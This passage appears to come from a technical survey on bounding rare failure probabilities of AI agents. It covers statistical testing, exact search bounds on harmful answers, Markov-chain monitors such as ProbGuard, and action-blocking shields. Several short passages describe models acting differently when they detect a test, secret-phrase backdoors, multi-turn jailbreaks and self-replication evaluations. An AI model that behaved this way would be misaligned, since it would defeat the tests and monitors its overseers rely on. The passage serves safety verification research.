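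Sampling alone can't show whether an agent that has waited for a million steps will wait forever or might delete data at the next step with a tiny probability. Knowing the smallest transition probability would help. If an engineer can guarantee that every possible transition has a probability of at least one in ten million, an agent that can leave its waiting state will do so within 30 million steps with a probability of at least 95%. If it is still waiting after that, the program can treat the state as permanent, with a small additional chance of error. A run can also circle through many states, and Budde and colleagues note that the program then has to store the states it has visited, so it loses its advantage in memory.

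The database agent is much easier to test. Only about three tasks in 100,000 are still running after 100 steps, so counting those as deletions hardly changes the result.

### A million miles and a billion hours

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of driving that far without a failure, so the confidence level is only 63%. At 95% confidence, a million miles without a failure show that the rate is below three per million, and it takes three million to show that it is below one.

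Aviation requires far lower rates. The usual target for a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system is at most one per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that, for software in general, testing can't practicably demonstrate very small failure probabilities because it takes too many trials.

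Engineers can reduce the number of test runs by adding an argument about the design, such as the redundancy that Dalrymple and colleagues mention. If two sensors each miss an obstacle once in 1,000 times, and they fail independently, both miss it once in a million times. Testing each sensor separately takes thousands of trials instead of millions. But fog may blind both sensors at once, and if their failures can depend on each other in any way, separate tests prove little about the pair. Engineers would then need to test the sensors together, which again takes millions of trials.

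### Exact limits for one prompt

With a language model, unlike a car, anyone who can run the network can compute the exact probability of a particular answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The possible answers to a prompt form a tree, which a program can search for harmful answers instead of sampling until one turns up.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) do this for one fixed prompt at a time. They compare the network's internal activations for harmful and harmless answers and use the difference to steer the search towards harmful branches. They identify harmful answers with a classifier or a list of forbidden words. The program adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The true risk is at least this sum, even if the steering works poorly.

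In one experiment, Llama-3.2-3B was asked for the best ways to rob a bank, with a limit of 1,000 generated tokens in total. Ordinary sampling produced about 35 answers, none of them harmful, so the Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of a harmful answer ran from 0 to 10%. With the same number of tokens and the same settings, the search proved that this probability was at least 1.3 in a million. For a question about explosives, the proven minimum for Phi-4 was never higher than about three in 100 trillion.

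These are guaranteed lower limits, with no confidence level attached. The result for Llama refutes a bound of one in a million for that prompt, but it can't confirm a bound of 1%.

In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) compute guaranteed upper and lower limits on the probability of a harmful answer. Their program always extends the most probable unfinished answer and tracks how much probability is still unresolved. Suppose the harmful answers found so far add up to 0.2% of the probability and the harmless ones to 99.3%. The remaining 0.5% could turn out either way, so the risk is between 0.2% and 0.7%, which proves a bound of 1%.

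Getting that far is realistic when a few short answers account for nearly all of the probability. It is much harder when answers are long. If the most probable answer has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, its probability is 0.003%, and the program would have to complete at least 37,000 answers to cover 99%. For this reason, the main results of *BEAVER* are about proving prompts risky. On tests of privacy, code security and toxicity, the program proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling method did with the same budget.

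In the same work, Wadhwa and colleagues combined exact limits with statistics by drawing adversarial prompts at random and checking each one with the program. For every task and model, they concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in the distribution were risky.

### Whole conversations

An attacker can spread a harmful request over several harmless-looking questions. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, test for this by sampling complete conversations. They arrange questions about a dangerous subject in a graph that links questions with similar meanings, and a random process picks a path through it. The language model answers each question, and a second model judges whether any answer reveals the dangerous information. In one variant, the process moves towards the harmful goal when the model answers and away from it when the model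 refuses.

Five questions chosen from a set of 100 can form up to ten billion sequences, but the number of sampled conversations needed doesn't depend on how many sequences are possible. The method gives a 95% confidence interval for the share of conversations that go wrong, so it can provide an upper limit as well as a lower one. For the worst model, the lower limit was as high as 70%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova Premier did best. The guarantee covers conversations drawn from the chosen random process, as judged by the second model.

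Another approach is to bound the probability that each turn is safe and multiply these bounds together. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, show that the result quickly becomes uninformative. If a model stays safe with probability at least 95% in each turn, whatever happened before, the guaranteed probability of staying safe throughout is 60% after ten turns and 8% after 50. They obtain higher guarantees by assuming that conversations stay within certain regions for long stretches, or that a safe conversation usually keeps most of its distance from danger.

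The formulas are proved, but their inputs are estimated from samples, typically 100 per region, so in practice the resulting bound is only an estimate. Even if none of the 100 samples shows a failure, the risk could still be 3% per turn, which can grow to 45% over 20 turns. The formal result also covers only small changes to a reference message, such as five altered characters, and does not cover an attacker who rephrases the request.

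### Splitting a rare failure into stages

With plain sampling, testers waste most of their effort on runs in which nothing happens. They can reduce this waste if a failure has recognisable stages. For the database agent, the risk of 1/201 is the chance of becoming exposed (1/11) multiplied by the risk once exposed (11/201). Measuring the overall risk directly to within about 10% takes 20,000 complete runs. Measuring the two factors separately, with half of the runs starting in "exposed", takes about 5,500 runs.

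Splitting saves more samples when the event is rarer. An event with a probability of one in 100,000 can be split into five stages, each with a probability of one in ten. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this takes around 100,000 samples instead of ten million.

The stages are less obvious in a language model's answer. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause generation at regular intervals and group the half-finished answers by the model's internal activations, which contain hints about how an answer will end. They copy answers in promising groups and drop some from crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. Finally, they add up the weights of the harmful answers.

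Liu, Didier and colleagues proved that this estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it is right on average. An unbiased estimate can still be far too low almost every time. For example, a method is unbiased if it returns zero in 999 of every 1,000 attempts and returns 1,000 times the true risk in the other one. The estimate they analyzed therefore provides no guaranteed limit on the risk.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, split events with probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-9 into stages. They worked directly with the activations of small networks, using a fitted approximation of their distribution. Any error in the approximation carries over to the result, so this too is only an estimate. The new method was usually more accurate than an older one that tends to overestimate, but the older one did better when they penalised underestimates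 heavily, as a safety engineer might.

*SCARCE* provides a lower bound on the risk, but a safety claim needs an upper bound. Under an assumption about the sampling, the estimate is at most 20 times the true risk with 95% confidence. An estimate of one in 100,000 then implies that the risk is at least one in two million, but the risk could still be much higher than the estimate.

*Importance sampling* makes the failure more common and corrects for this afterwards. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train an altered copy of a language model to produce the rare event often. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of an occurrence. They tested the method on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish by other means. For events rarer than one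 in ten million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training of the copy. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of the estimates for a typical event this rare fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

The altered copy may learn one way to fail and ignore others. The estimate then leaves out the ignored failures, and the samples don't show that they are missing. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that has the same weakness and also gives only an estimate. It repeatedly rewrites parts of a story and favours the versions that are unusually hard to read. The paper computes error ranges by resampling its data, but resampling can't account for stories that the search never reached. When Yang and colleagues tried this approach on events rarer than about one in 100,000,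 it found none of them.

### Evidence from intermediate checkpoints

Evaluators also test in stages when the bad event is an agent completing a dangerous task, such as setting up a copy of itself. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided such tasks into milestones and started the agent from a prepared state before each one. On one task with four milestones, two Gemini models failed all ten attempts at every milestone.

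Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculate what these 40 failures show at a confidence level of 97.5%. Forty failed attempts at the complete task would only show that its probability of success is below 8.8%. With milestones, the worst case consistent with the record is an 8.8% probability of passing each of the four. The probability of passing all four in a row is then 0.088^4, or about 0.006%, which is almost 1,500 times lower than the limit without milestones.

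The risk in deployment also depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Suppose the evaluators want at most a 1% chance that the agent ever completes the task, and count each try at a milestone as one attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. Such a streak can end at B − 3 places in a series of B attempts, so the risk is at most (B − 3) × 0.006%, which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more precise computer-assisted proof raises this limit to 185. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and the same test results are enough to keep the bound below 1% for only ten attempts.

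| What a failure erases | Attempts covered by the 40 failures |
|---|---|
| all progress | 169 by hand, 185 by computer |
| nothing but the attempt | 10 |

These are guaranteed upper limits, which makes them more useful for a safety bound than the estimates above. But the guarantee assumes that the chance of passing a milestone is never higher in deployment than in the tests, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and the tests don't check it.

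Multiplying milestone success rates assumes that the milestones are independent, and a hidden common cause is enough to break that assumption. Suppose an agent has the right password in 5% of its deployments, and passes every milestone when it has the password and none when it doesn't. Each milestone tested separately has a 5% success rate. Multiplying the rates for two milestones gives 0.25%, but the true probability of passing both is 5%. The estimate can also be wrong if the agent learns from its failures or finds a route that skips a milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Højmark and others report that milestone tests can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

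### Which inputs did the test cover?

A confidence limit applies only to the distribution from which the testers drew their runs. If the company tests its agent on 299 routine maintenance tasks, the limit it gets covers only routine maintenance. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tested models that answer a question only if their stated confidence exceeds a threshold. Thresholds chosen on one set of questions to keep the error rate at or below 20% produced error rates of 21% to 51% on another set.

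The system itself can cause such a change. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to having them on the road. The million clean miles would then have been driven in different traffic from what the cars now face.

Attackers are worse, because they look for inputs on which the system fails. Suppose the database agent never deletes anything in routine tasks, but 2% of its tasks come from attackers who succeed half the time. The probability of a deletion is then 1% per task, however many routine tests the agent has passed. *SCARCE* accounts for attackers explicitly by multiplying the success rate of attacks by an assumed share of attackers among users. The result depends on that share being accurate, and the success rate rises if attackers improve their methods. When Wang, Dong and colleagues switched to a different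 style of attack without recalibrating, their estimate was off by about 42%.

Random sampling can't establish a bound that has to hold for every possible input. A saboteur might have trained the model to misbehave whenever a prompt contains a secret phrase, and millions of ordinary prompts would never include it. Testers can search for dangerous inputs, but a more skilful attacker may find ones they missed. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

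A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. If it recognises every test and behaves perfectly in all of them, a clean record of any length is compatible with any risk in deployment. If it mistakes one test in ten for real use, a 1% risk in deployment causes failures in only 0.1% of tests, and the company needs about 3,000 clean runs instead of 299. To choose the right number, the testers would have to know how often the model recognises a test, which they can't learn from a clean record.

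## Can the bound be checked on a model learned from an AI agent's past behaviour?

Nobody can write down the transition probabilities of an agent built on a language model, but a program can estimate them from recordings of the agent at work. The program builds a Markov chain from the estimates, and a model checker computes the probability of the bad event from each state. While the agent is running, a monitor can look up the probability for its current state. The accuracy of these probabilities depends on how many recordings there are and how well the states describe the agent's situation.

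### From recordings to a risk

ProbGuard, a monitor originally called Pro2Guard, checks a bound on a model learned from an agent's past behaviour. One of its examples is a household robot that must not stay out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. An expert first chooses *predicates*, which are yes-or-no questions about the robot's situation. In this example, they are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for too long. All situations with the same answers become one abstract state. The state is bad if the stove is on and the robot has been away for too long. The expert also lists steps that can't happen, such as a car reaching its destination after a crash.

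The program turns each recorded run into a sequence of abstract states and counts the steps between them. In the published example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and its next step was to turn the stove on in 31 of them. Plain counting gives this step a probability of 31/184, or about 17%. It would give a probability of zero to any possible step that never occurs in the recordings, so ProbGuard uses *smoothing*, which adds 1 to the count of every possible step before calculating the probabilities.

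While the robot is working, the monitor determines its current abstract state and uses the model checker PRISM to compute P=?[G ¬bad], the probability of never reaching the bad state from there. If this probability is below a chosen threshold, the monitor intervenes. For example, with a threshold of 0.9 and a computed probability of 0.86, it adds a warning to the language model's prompt that contains the rule, the current state and the reason for the alarm. The robot might then turn off the stove before leaving. A new calculation takes about 430 milliseconds, but the chain doesn't change during operation, so the program can calculate these probabilities for all states in advance. Looking one up took less than 50 milliseconds in chains of up to 32 states.

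### Who chooses the states?

ProbGuard learns its chain before deployment and then keeps it fixed. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes learning the model while the agent runs. The monitor updates an MDP after each tool call, with the agent's tools as the actions, and the model checker Storm periodically recomputes the probabilities. The demonstration used RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes software bugs. In the paper's illustration, the agent follows up a hypothesis about a bug by searching the code 75% of the time and by looking for similar function calls 25% of the time. The paper describes a proof of concept and doesn't measure whether the monitor makes an agent safer.

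A model that keeps learning can follow an agent whose behaviour changes, but its early probabilities are estimated from very few observations. Checking the bound after each update also gives an agent whose true risk is above the bound another chance to pass by luck. A company that accepts the agent the first time the computed risk falls below the bound makes the same mistake as a tester who extends a test until the agent passes.

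Both systems need a person to define the states. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) automates this step with a decision tree. The program records variables such as the number of files written and whether the tests have passed. It then finds the yes-or-no question about these variables whose answer best predicts which tool the agent will use next, splits the recordings into two groups by the answer, and repeats this within each group. The final groups are the abstract states.

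A tree that predicts the agent's next tool well may still predict danger poorly. If an agent runs the same command on a test copy and on the live database, the tree may put both cases in the same state, although only the second can destroy live data. Koohestani and colleagues plan to correct such errors by splitting a state whenever the model checker finds a dangerous path that no recorded run supports, but they haven't built this part yet. In a small test with 1,000 normal and 1,000 altered sequences of file operations, the program detected unusual lengths and unusual mixes of reading and writing, but it raised many false alarms about the mixes.

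Verifying a bound requires Pmax, the probability in the worst case, but TriCEGAR can also warn when Pmin, the best case, is too high. In the database MDP, Pmin is 1/1001 (about 0.1%), so a company that checked only Pmin against a bound of 0.2% would get no warning about an agent that never asks for a review, whose risk is 1/201 (about 0.5%). Even Pmax covers only the actions in the recordings, because TriCEGAR leaves out everything it has not observed.

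Hand-made predicates seem to account for much of ProbGuard's accuracy. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reimplemented ProbGuard for general language-model agents, for which no such predicates exist, and used the agent's current type of activity as the state. On recordings of the coding agent SWE-agent, the best of 20 settings for this version gave a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one in 68% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper's own method, which also learns an automaton from the recordings, achieved 80%.

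### What ProbGuard achieved

The household tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, in a simulated home. When the probability of staying safe fell below the threshold, the monitor either halted the task or added a warning to the prompt and let the agent continue. The last column is the number of unsafe tasks divided by the combined number of unsafe and completed tasks.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe | Completed | Unsafe share of the two |
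|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.63% | 59.38% | 41% |
| warning in the prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 23% |
| halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 37% |
| halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 34% |
| halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 20% |
| halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 20% |

With the strictest halting rule, only 2.60% of tasks were unsafe, but at least 87% were neither unsafe nor completed. Halting 87% of tasks at random would also have reduced the unsafe share of all tasks, to about 5%. The last column shows how well the monitor selected which tasks to halt. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 halved both the unsafe tasks and the completed tasks, so the stricter monitor halted more tasks but selected them no better. The warning in the prompt did almost as well in the last column and preserved far more of the agent's work.

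*ProbGuard* also reports tests with Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and doesn't use a language model. In seven simulated scenarios that ended in a traffic violation or a collision, the monitor always warned beforehand. The false-alarm tests used safe runs from six other scenarios.

| Required probability of staying safe | Shortest and longest warning time | False alarms |
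|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The monitor gave the longest warnings at a threshold where it also raised an alarm on every safe run. At 0.3 it raised no false alarms, but in three of the seven scenarios it gave less than a second's warning before the violation. A threshold of 0.3 also means that the monitor raises an alarm only when its estimated probability of a violation exceeds 70%. If the company wanted an alarm whenever the conditional risk exceeded 1%, it would have to set the threshold to 0.99, and this driving monitor would then flag every safe run.

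These results show that a learned chain can give useful warnings, but they don't verify a bound for the agent, with or without the monitor. The chain describes the agent as it behaved in the recordings, when nothing was halting it or adding warnings to its prompt. The 2.60% comes from counting unsafe tasks, so it has the same uncertainty as any other test result.

### What can 30 runs show?

ProbGuard learned each chain from only 30 runs. The paper calls this a deliberately small budget and calculates how many runs would guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the computed probability is within 0.1 of the true one. For a single requirement, this takes between 185 and 1,016 runs. A stronger guarantee covers a whole family of requirements at once, including ones nobody has thought of yet. For the household agents, it takes between 530 and about 100,000 runs.

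Even these numbers of runs are far too small to verify the company's bound of 1%. With an error of up to 0.1, or 10 percentage points, a computed risk of 0.5% is compatible with a true risk of 10.5%. The error would have to be at most half a percentage point, which takes about 2,400 runs by the theorem behind the smaller range.

If the chain is learned from 30 runs of the database agent, the probability that none of them contains a deletion is (200/201)^30, or 86%. In that case, plain counting gives the step from "exposed" to "bad" a probability of zero. The model checker then correctly computes that the learned chain has no risk, so the agent passes any bound, even zero. Direct counting of 30 runs without a deletion shows only that the risk is below 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

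Smoothing replaces the zero with a number that depends mostly on the smoothing constant. In 30 tasks, the agent takes about 300 steps in "working" and enters "exposed" about three times. "Exposed" has two possible next states, so adding 1 to each count after three visits without a deletion gives deletion a probability of (0 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.2, four times the true value of 0.05. With the "working" row smoothed as well, the computed risk per task is 2.5%, five times the true risk, and the agent fails the 1% test. If we add 0.1 to each count instead of 1, the same recordings give a computed risk of 0.3%, and the agent passes.

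The result also depends on which steps the expert considers possible. If the expert allows a direct step from "working" to "bad", smoothing by 1 gives that step a positive probability too, and the computed risk more than doubles. These effects shrink as data accumulate. After 1,000 visits to "exposed" with 50 deletions, smoothing changes the estimate from 5% to 5.1%.

### Does the chain add anything to counting failures?

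If the chain comes from plain counting, the runs are complete and there is no deadline, the chain's risk at the start of a run equals the share of recorded runs that ended badly, so the chain adds nothing to that estimate. If five of 1,000 recorded tasks end in a deletion, the learned chain has a risk of exactly 0.5%, whatever abstract states the expert chose. The counts balance because every recorded visit to a state begins with the start of a run or an arrival from another state, and ends with a departure. A chain with these proportions therefore sends the same share of runs into "bad" as the recordings did.

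For the company's original question, building a chain thus takes more work than dividing five by 1,000 but gives the same result, and the confidence limits for counted failures still apply. Unlike the overall share, though, the chain lets the company estimate things such as how risky the agent's present state is, how much of the risk falls within the first ten steps, or what would happen if exposed agents always asked for a review. These estimates rest on fewer of the recorded observations and depend on the structure of the chain.

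That structure can magnify small errors. The standby agent from the section on model checking deletes data with probability one in ten million per step and shuts down with the same probability, so its risk is 1/2. If the deletion probability is overestimated by just one in ten million, the computed risk rises by about 17 percentage points, to 2/3.

The driving models in *ProbGuard* have the same weakness. The car usually stays in one abstract state for a long time, with a probability above 99.9% at each step, and some steps to other states have probabilities below one in 100,000. Errors could grow by a factor of between ten million and 100 million, so the stronger guarantee would have needed an impractical number of runs. For driving, *ProbGuard* therefore used plain counting and gave only the guarantee about a single requirement.

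Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, recorded more runs, 357 in total, by having Claude Sonnet carry out 40 office and programming tasks several times each. They assigned each step one of five risk levels (safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated) based on the most sensitive data the agent had read, the most powerful tool it had used and whether its actions could be undone. In a typical violation, an agent read confidential data for a legitimate reason and later sent an email outside the company. The learned chain predicted the next level correctly 66% of the time with 35 runs, 72% with 178 and about 74% with 357. They concluded that roughly 200 runs are enough for a chain this coarse. But this accuracy measures how well the chain predicts common steps. A chain could omit a step with a probability of one in 1,000 and lose almost no accuracy, even if that step was the only way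 to reach the bad state.

### Intervals instead of single numbers

A single estimate such as "1% chance of becoming exposed" doesn't show how many observations it is based on, which may be few. An *interval Markov chain* replaces each transition probability with a range, as in the model of camera errors, and the model checker computes the worst case within those ranges. In each backward step, it gives as much probability as the ranges allow to the riskiest next state, then to the second riskiest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

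Suppose the chance of becoming exposed is somewhere between 0.005 and 0.02, and the chance of finishing is known to be 0.10. "Exposed" is riskier than "working", so in the worst case the agent becomes exposed with probability 0.02 and stays in "working" with probability 0.88. The equations are then:

x = 0.88x + 0.02y

y = 0.95x + 0.05

The first gives y = 6x, and the second then gives x = 1/101, or 0.99%, so the agent still narrowly meets the 1% bound. If the chance of a deletion in "exposed" is also uncertain, between 0.04 and 0.06, the worst case rises to 1.19% and the best case is 0.20%. The bound lies between them, so the company can't tell from the recordings whether the agent meets it, and needs more runs. With single estimates, the chain would have given 0.5%, and the agent would have passed.

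The uncertainty in an estimated probability can grow quickly over several steps. In *SafetyDrift*, agents in the "critical" state moved to "violated" with an estimated probability of 7% per step and otherwise stayed in "critical". Their risk of reaching "violated" within five steps is therefore about 30%. The 95% interval for the single-step probability is 5% to 10%, which gives a five-step risk of 23% to 41%. Dhodapkar and Pishori publish the single-step intervals, but their monitor uses only the estimates.

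*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) carries the uncertainty through to the final result. Its program, TraceToChain, automatically groups similar steps into states, smooths the counts and computes a 95% interval for each probability in two ways. For chains based on published summaries of seven agent frameworks, a typical interval for a transition probability was about 0.11 wide and the widest were over 0.3, which is too wide to verify a bound of 1%.

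Putting an interval on every transition can also give a looser bound than counting failures directly. Suppose the company records 1,000 tasks with 10,000 working steps, 100 exposures and five deletions. Direct counting gives an upper limit of 1.05% per task, as in the section on testing. To get the same overall confidence from two intervals, we have to split the permitted error between them. The upper limits are then 1.2% for becoming exposed and 11.3% for a deletion once exposed. Combining these gives a worst-case risk of about 1.4% per task, even if we treat the chance of finishing as known. This worst case assumes that both estimates are too low by that much at once, which is unlikely. Intervals are therefore most useful for questions that direct counting can't answer, such as the risk in a later state.

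### When the present state is not enough

All these calculations rely on the Markov assumption. It fails if two situations in the same abstract state have different futures and the earlier part of the run shows which one the agent is in.

Suppose half of the database agent's tasks use a test copy, where a risky command can't harm live data, and half use the live database, where it deletes data with probability 10%. The abstraction doesn't record which database the agent is using, so counting over both kinds of task gives a deletion probability of about 5% in "exposed", and the learned chain almost matches the original table. Its starting risk of about 0.5% is correct for this mix of tasks. But the monitor reports a conditional risk of about 5.5% for every exposed agent, when the true value is zero on the test copy and about 11% on the live database.

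More recordings narrow the interval around 5%, which makes the estimate look more reliable even though it applies to neither kind of task. The guarantee in *ProbGuard* doesn't help because, as the paper acknowledges, it covers estimation errors but not errors caused by a poor choice of states. If the company later assigns the agent only to the live database, the risk per task doubles to 0.99%, although the agent hasn't changed.

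In the chain that *SafetyDrift* learned from all the tasks together, an agent at the "mild" level has a 46% chance of a violation within five steps, while an agent at the "critical" level has only a 30% chance. The "critical" level has the lower risk because its states came from every type of task, while the "mild" states came disproportionately from research and communication tasks, and all 100 of those runs ended in a violation. When Dhodapkar and Pishori learned a separate chain for each type of task, the risk at the "mild" level was 85% in research and communication, and the risk at every level was below 5% in system administration and debugging.

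The same chain also has no state for a finished task, so it implies that every agent will eventually commit a violation, with probability 1. Only 186 of the 357 recorded runs contain a violation. In the others, the agent finished its task and stopped. Dhodapkar and Pishori point out that the probability of 1 applies only to agents that run indefinitely, and they use a horizon of a few steps for their monitor.

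A model can be good enough for warnings even if its probabilities are inaccurate. A statistical test clearly rejected the Markov assumption for the *SafetyDrift* data, and using the last three risk levels instead of one raised the accuracy of the next prediction from 75% to 84%. Yet the monitor with one Markov chain per task type detected 36 of the 38 violations in the test runs and raised false alarms on four of the 34 safe runs. A version that used the last two levels had the same results. A monitor only has to give dangerous runs higher scores than safe ones to warn well, whereas verifying a bound requires the scores to be correct as probabilities.

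### Testing the assumption

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends rejecting a learned chain unless it passes two tests. The memory test checks whether the last two states together predict the next state better than the present state alone, by enough to justify the extra parameters. The timing test checks whether successful runs take as long in the chain as in the recordings. In simulations, 30 data sets from true Markov chains all passed both tests. In another 15 data sets, the next state also depended on the state before the present one. The memory test detected this in all 15, and the timing test in none. The paper leaves raw recordings from established agent benchmarks for future work.

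Passing these tests is weaker evidence than it may seem. The database agent with two kinds of task would probably pass both. It always enters "exposed" from "working", so the previous state doesn't show which database it is using. Successful tasks also take almost the same time on either database. To discover the problem, someone has to suspect that the choice of database matters and record which one the agent uses.

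Once that fact is recorded, splitting "exposed" into two states, one for each database, fixes the problem. A monitor with a threshold of 10% would then warn about every exposure on the live database and none on the test copy. But each new state gets only half of the recorded visits, and every further distinction divides the data again. In *SafetyDrift*, the debugging tasks look safe when they have their own chain, with a violation in only two of 67 runs. By Clopper and Pearson's method, however, those two violations are compatible with a risk of up to 9% per run.

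## Can a monitor that blocks actions keep the probability below the bound?

A *shield* is a monitor that checks each action before the agent carries it out, and blocks or replaces the action if it is too dangerous. If a test shows that an agent has a 2% risk, a shield can lower it. Fewer tasks ended badly when ProbGuard halted tasks or added warnings, but there was no proof of how many would. Most of the shields below come with proofs about an MDP that models the agent's surroundings. Some of these proofs cover every policy, so they still apply after the company retrains its agent.

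*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes two designs. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces a forbidden action with another, such as braking. For both designs, a model checker first computes the risk of each action in each state, which is the probability of reaching the bad state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. During a run, the shield only has to look up these risks.

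### Blocking every possible danger

Suppose the database agent can also cancel a pending command. In "exposed", cancelling always leads back to "working". Running the command deletes live data with probability 5%, and asking for a review lowers this to 1%. If the bound is zero, it is enough for the shield to permit an action only if the agent can still avoid the bad state with certainty, whatever happens next. In "exposed", the shield therefore permits only cancelling. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, call a shield that follows this rule the classical shield.

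Checking one step ahead is enough to prevent a deletion throughout the run. The agent starts in a state from which it can avoid a deletion with certainty, and every permitted action leads to another such state. The bad state isn't one of them, so the agent never reaches it. The shield also never blocks an agent that already has zero risk, because such an agent never takes an action after which a deletion might become unavoidable.

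With a bound of 1%, the classical shield blocks too much. An agent that runs every pending command has a risk of 1/201, well within the bound, but the shield still cancels all of its commands, including those the job requires. On a public road, where every manoeuvre carries some risk, the classical shield would block every action. Heck and colleagues therefore use a version that permits only the safest actions in each state. It guarantees any bound that some policy can meet, but it leaves the agent very little freedom.

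### Tolerating a little extra risk

A *δ-shield* compares the risk of each action with the lowest risk available in the same state. The multiplicative version permits an action if its risk is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest risk. If a risk-free action exists, this version permits only risk-free actions, since any multiple of zero is zero, and it behaves like a classical shield. The additive version permits an action if its risk exceeds the lowest risk by at most a fixed amount.

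This tolerance is hard to choose. For the database agent, running a pending command raises the risk by five percentage points. If the company sets the tolerance equal to its bound of 1%, the shield cancels every command, even though running them all would meet the bound. If the company sets it to 5%, the shield allows every command, and would still do so if the bound were 0.1% and the agent violated it.

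Heck and colleagues show that no tolerance works in a three-step example with a bound of 20%. In each of the first two steps, the agent chooses between a harmless action and one that leads to the bad state with probability 10%. The last step has a 10% risk that the agent can't avoid.

| Risky actions taken | Probability of reaching the bad state |
|---|---|
| none | 10% |
| one | 19% |
| both | 27.1% |

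The agent can take at most one risky action without exceeding the bound. In the first step, the risky action raises the lowest achievable risk from 10% to 19%. If the bad event has not occurred by the second step, the agent faces the same choice between 10% and 19%, because only the unavoidable 10% lies ahead. A δ-shield that permits the risky action in the first step therefore also permits it in the second, and an agent that takes it both times exceeds the bound. A δ-shield with a lower tolerance blocks the risky action in both steps, even for an agent that would have taken it only once.

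Limiting the conditional risk to the bound doesn't help either. An agent that survives one risky action and then takes another has a conditional risk of 19%, which is still below the 20% limit. The shield has to count the risk the agent has already taken, even though the bad event didn't happen.

### Why no shield can do both

Memory is enough in the three-step example if the agent doesn't choose at random, but not in general. Suppose the agent is sent at random into the left or the right room, each with probability 0.5. Each room has a harmless button and a harmful one, which always leads to the bad state. The bound is 0.5.

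| Harmful button in the left room | Harmful button in the right room | Risk | Meets the bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | yes |
| yes | no | 0.5 | yes |
| no | yes | 0.5 | yes |
| yes | yes | 1 | no |

We want the shield to be *safe*, meaning that every agent meets the bound when the shield is active. We also want it to be *permissive*, meaning that it never changes the behaviour of an agent that meets the bound without the shield.

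A permissive shield must allow the harmful button in the left room, because an agent that presses it only there meets the bound. It must allow the button in the right room for the same reason. Now consider an agent that presses the button in both rooms. In the left room, the shield can't distinguish this agent from one that presses the button only there, so it must allow the press. The same happens in the right room. The agent therefore reaches the bad state with probability 1, so the shield isn't safe. A safe shield must block the button in at least one room, which interferes with an agent that meets the bound.

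Heck and colleagues extend this to every bound strictly between 0 and 1, proving that for each one there is a small MDP without loops on which no shield is both safe and permissive. For a bound of 1%, we can add a random step before the two rooms, which leads to them in 2% of runs and ends the other runs safely. One harmful choice then gives a risk of 1%, which meets the bound, and two give a risk of 2%, which violates it. Bounds of one half or more don't need the random step, because one harmful choice still meets the bound and two still violate it.

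The theorem applies even to a shield that records the entire run and has access to the probabilities with which the agent chose each action. Such a shield still lacks information about what the agent would have done in the other room. The bound constrains the tree of all possible runs, but the shield observes only one path through it. A bound of zero avoids this problem because a single harmful choice violates it, so the risk in one room doesn't have to be balanced against the risk in the other.

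The shield in the theorem also has to work without access to the agent's policy. If engineers had the complete policy and a model small enough to check, they could compute the policy's risk beforehand and switch the shield off if the risk met the bound. The theorem is therefore most relevant to agents that are still learning or whose policy is too large to analyse.

### Assuming the best or the worst

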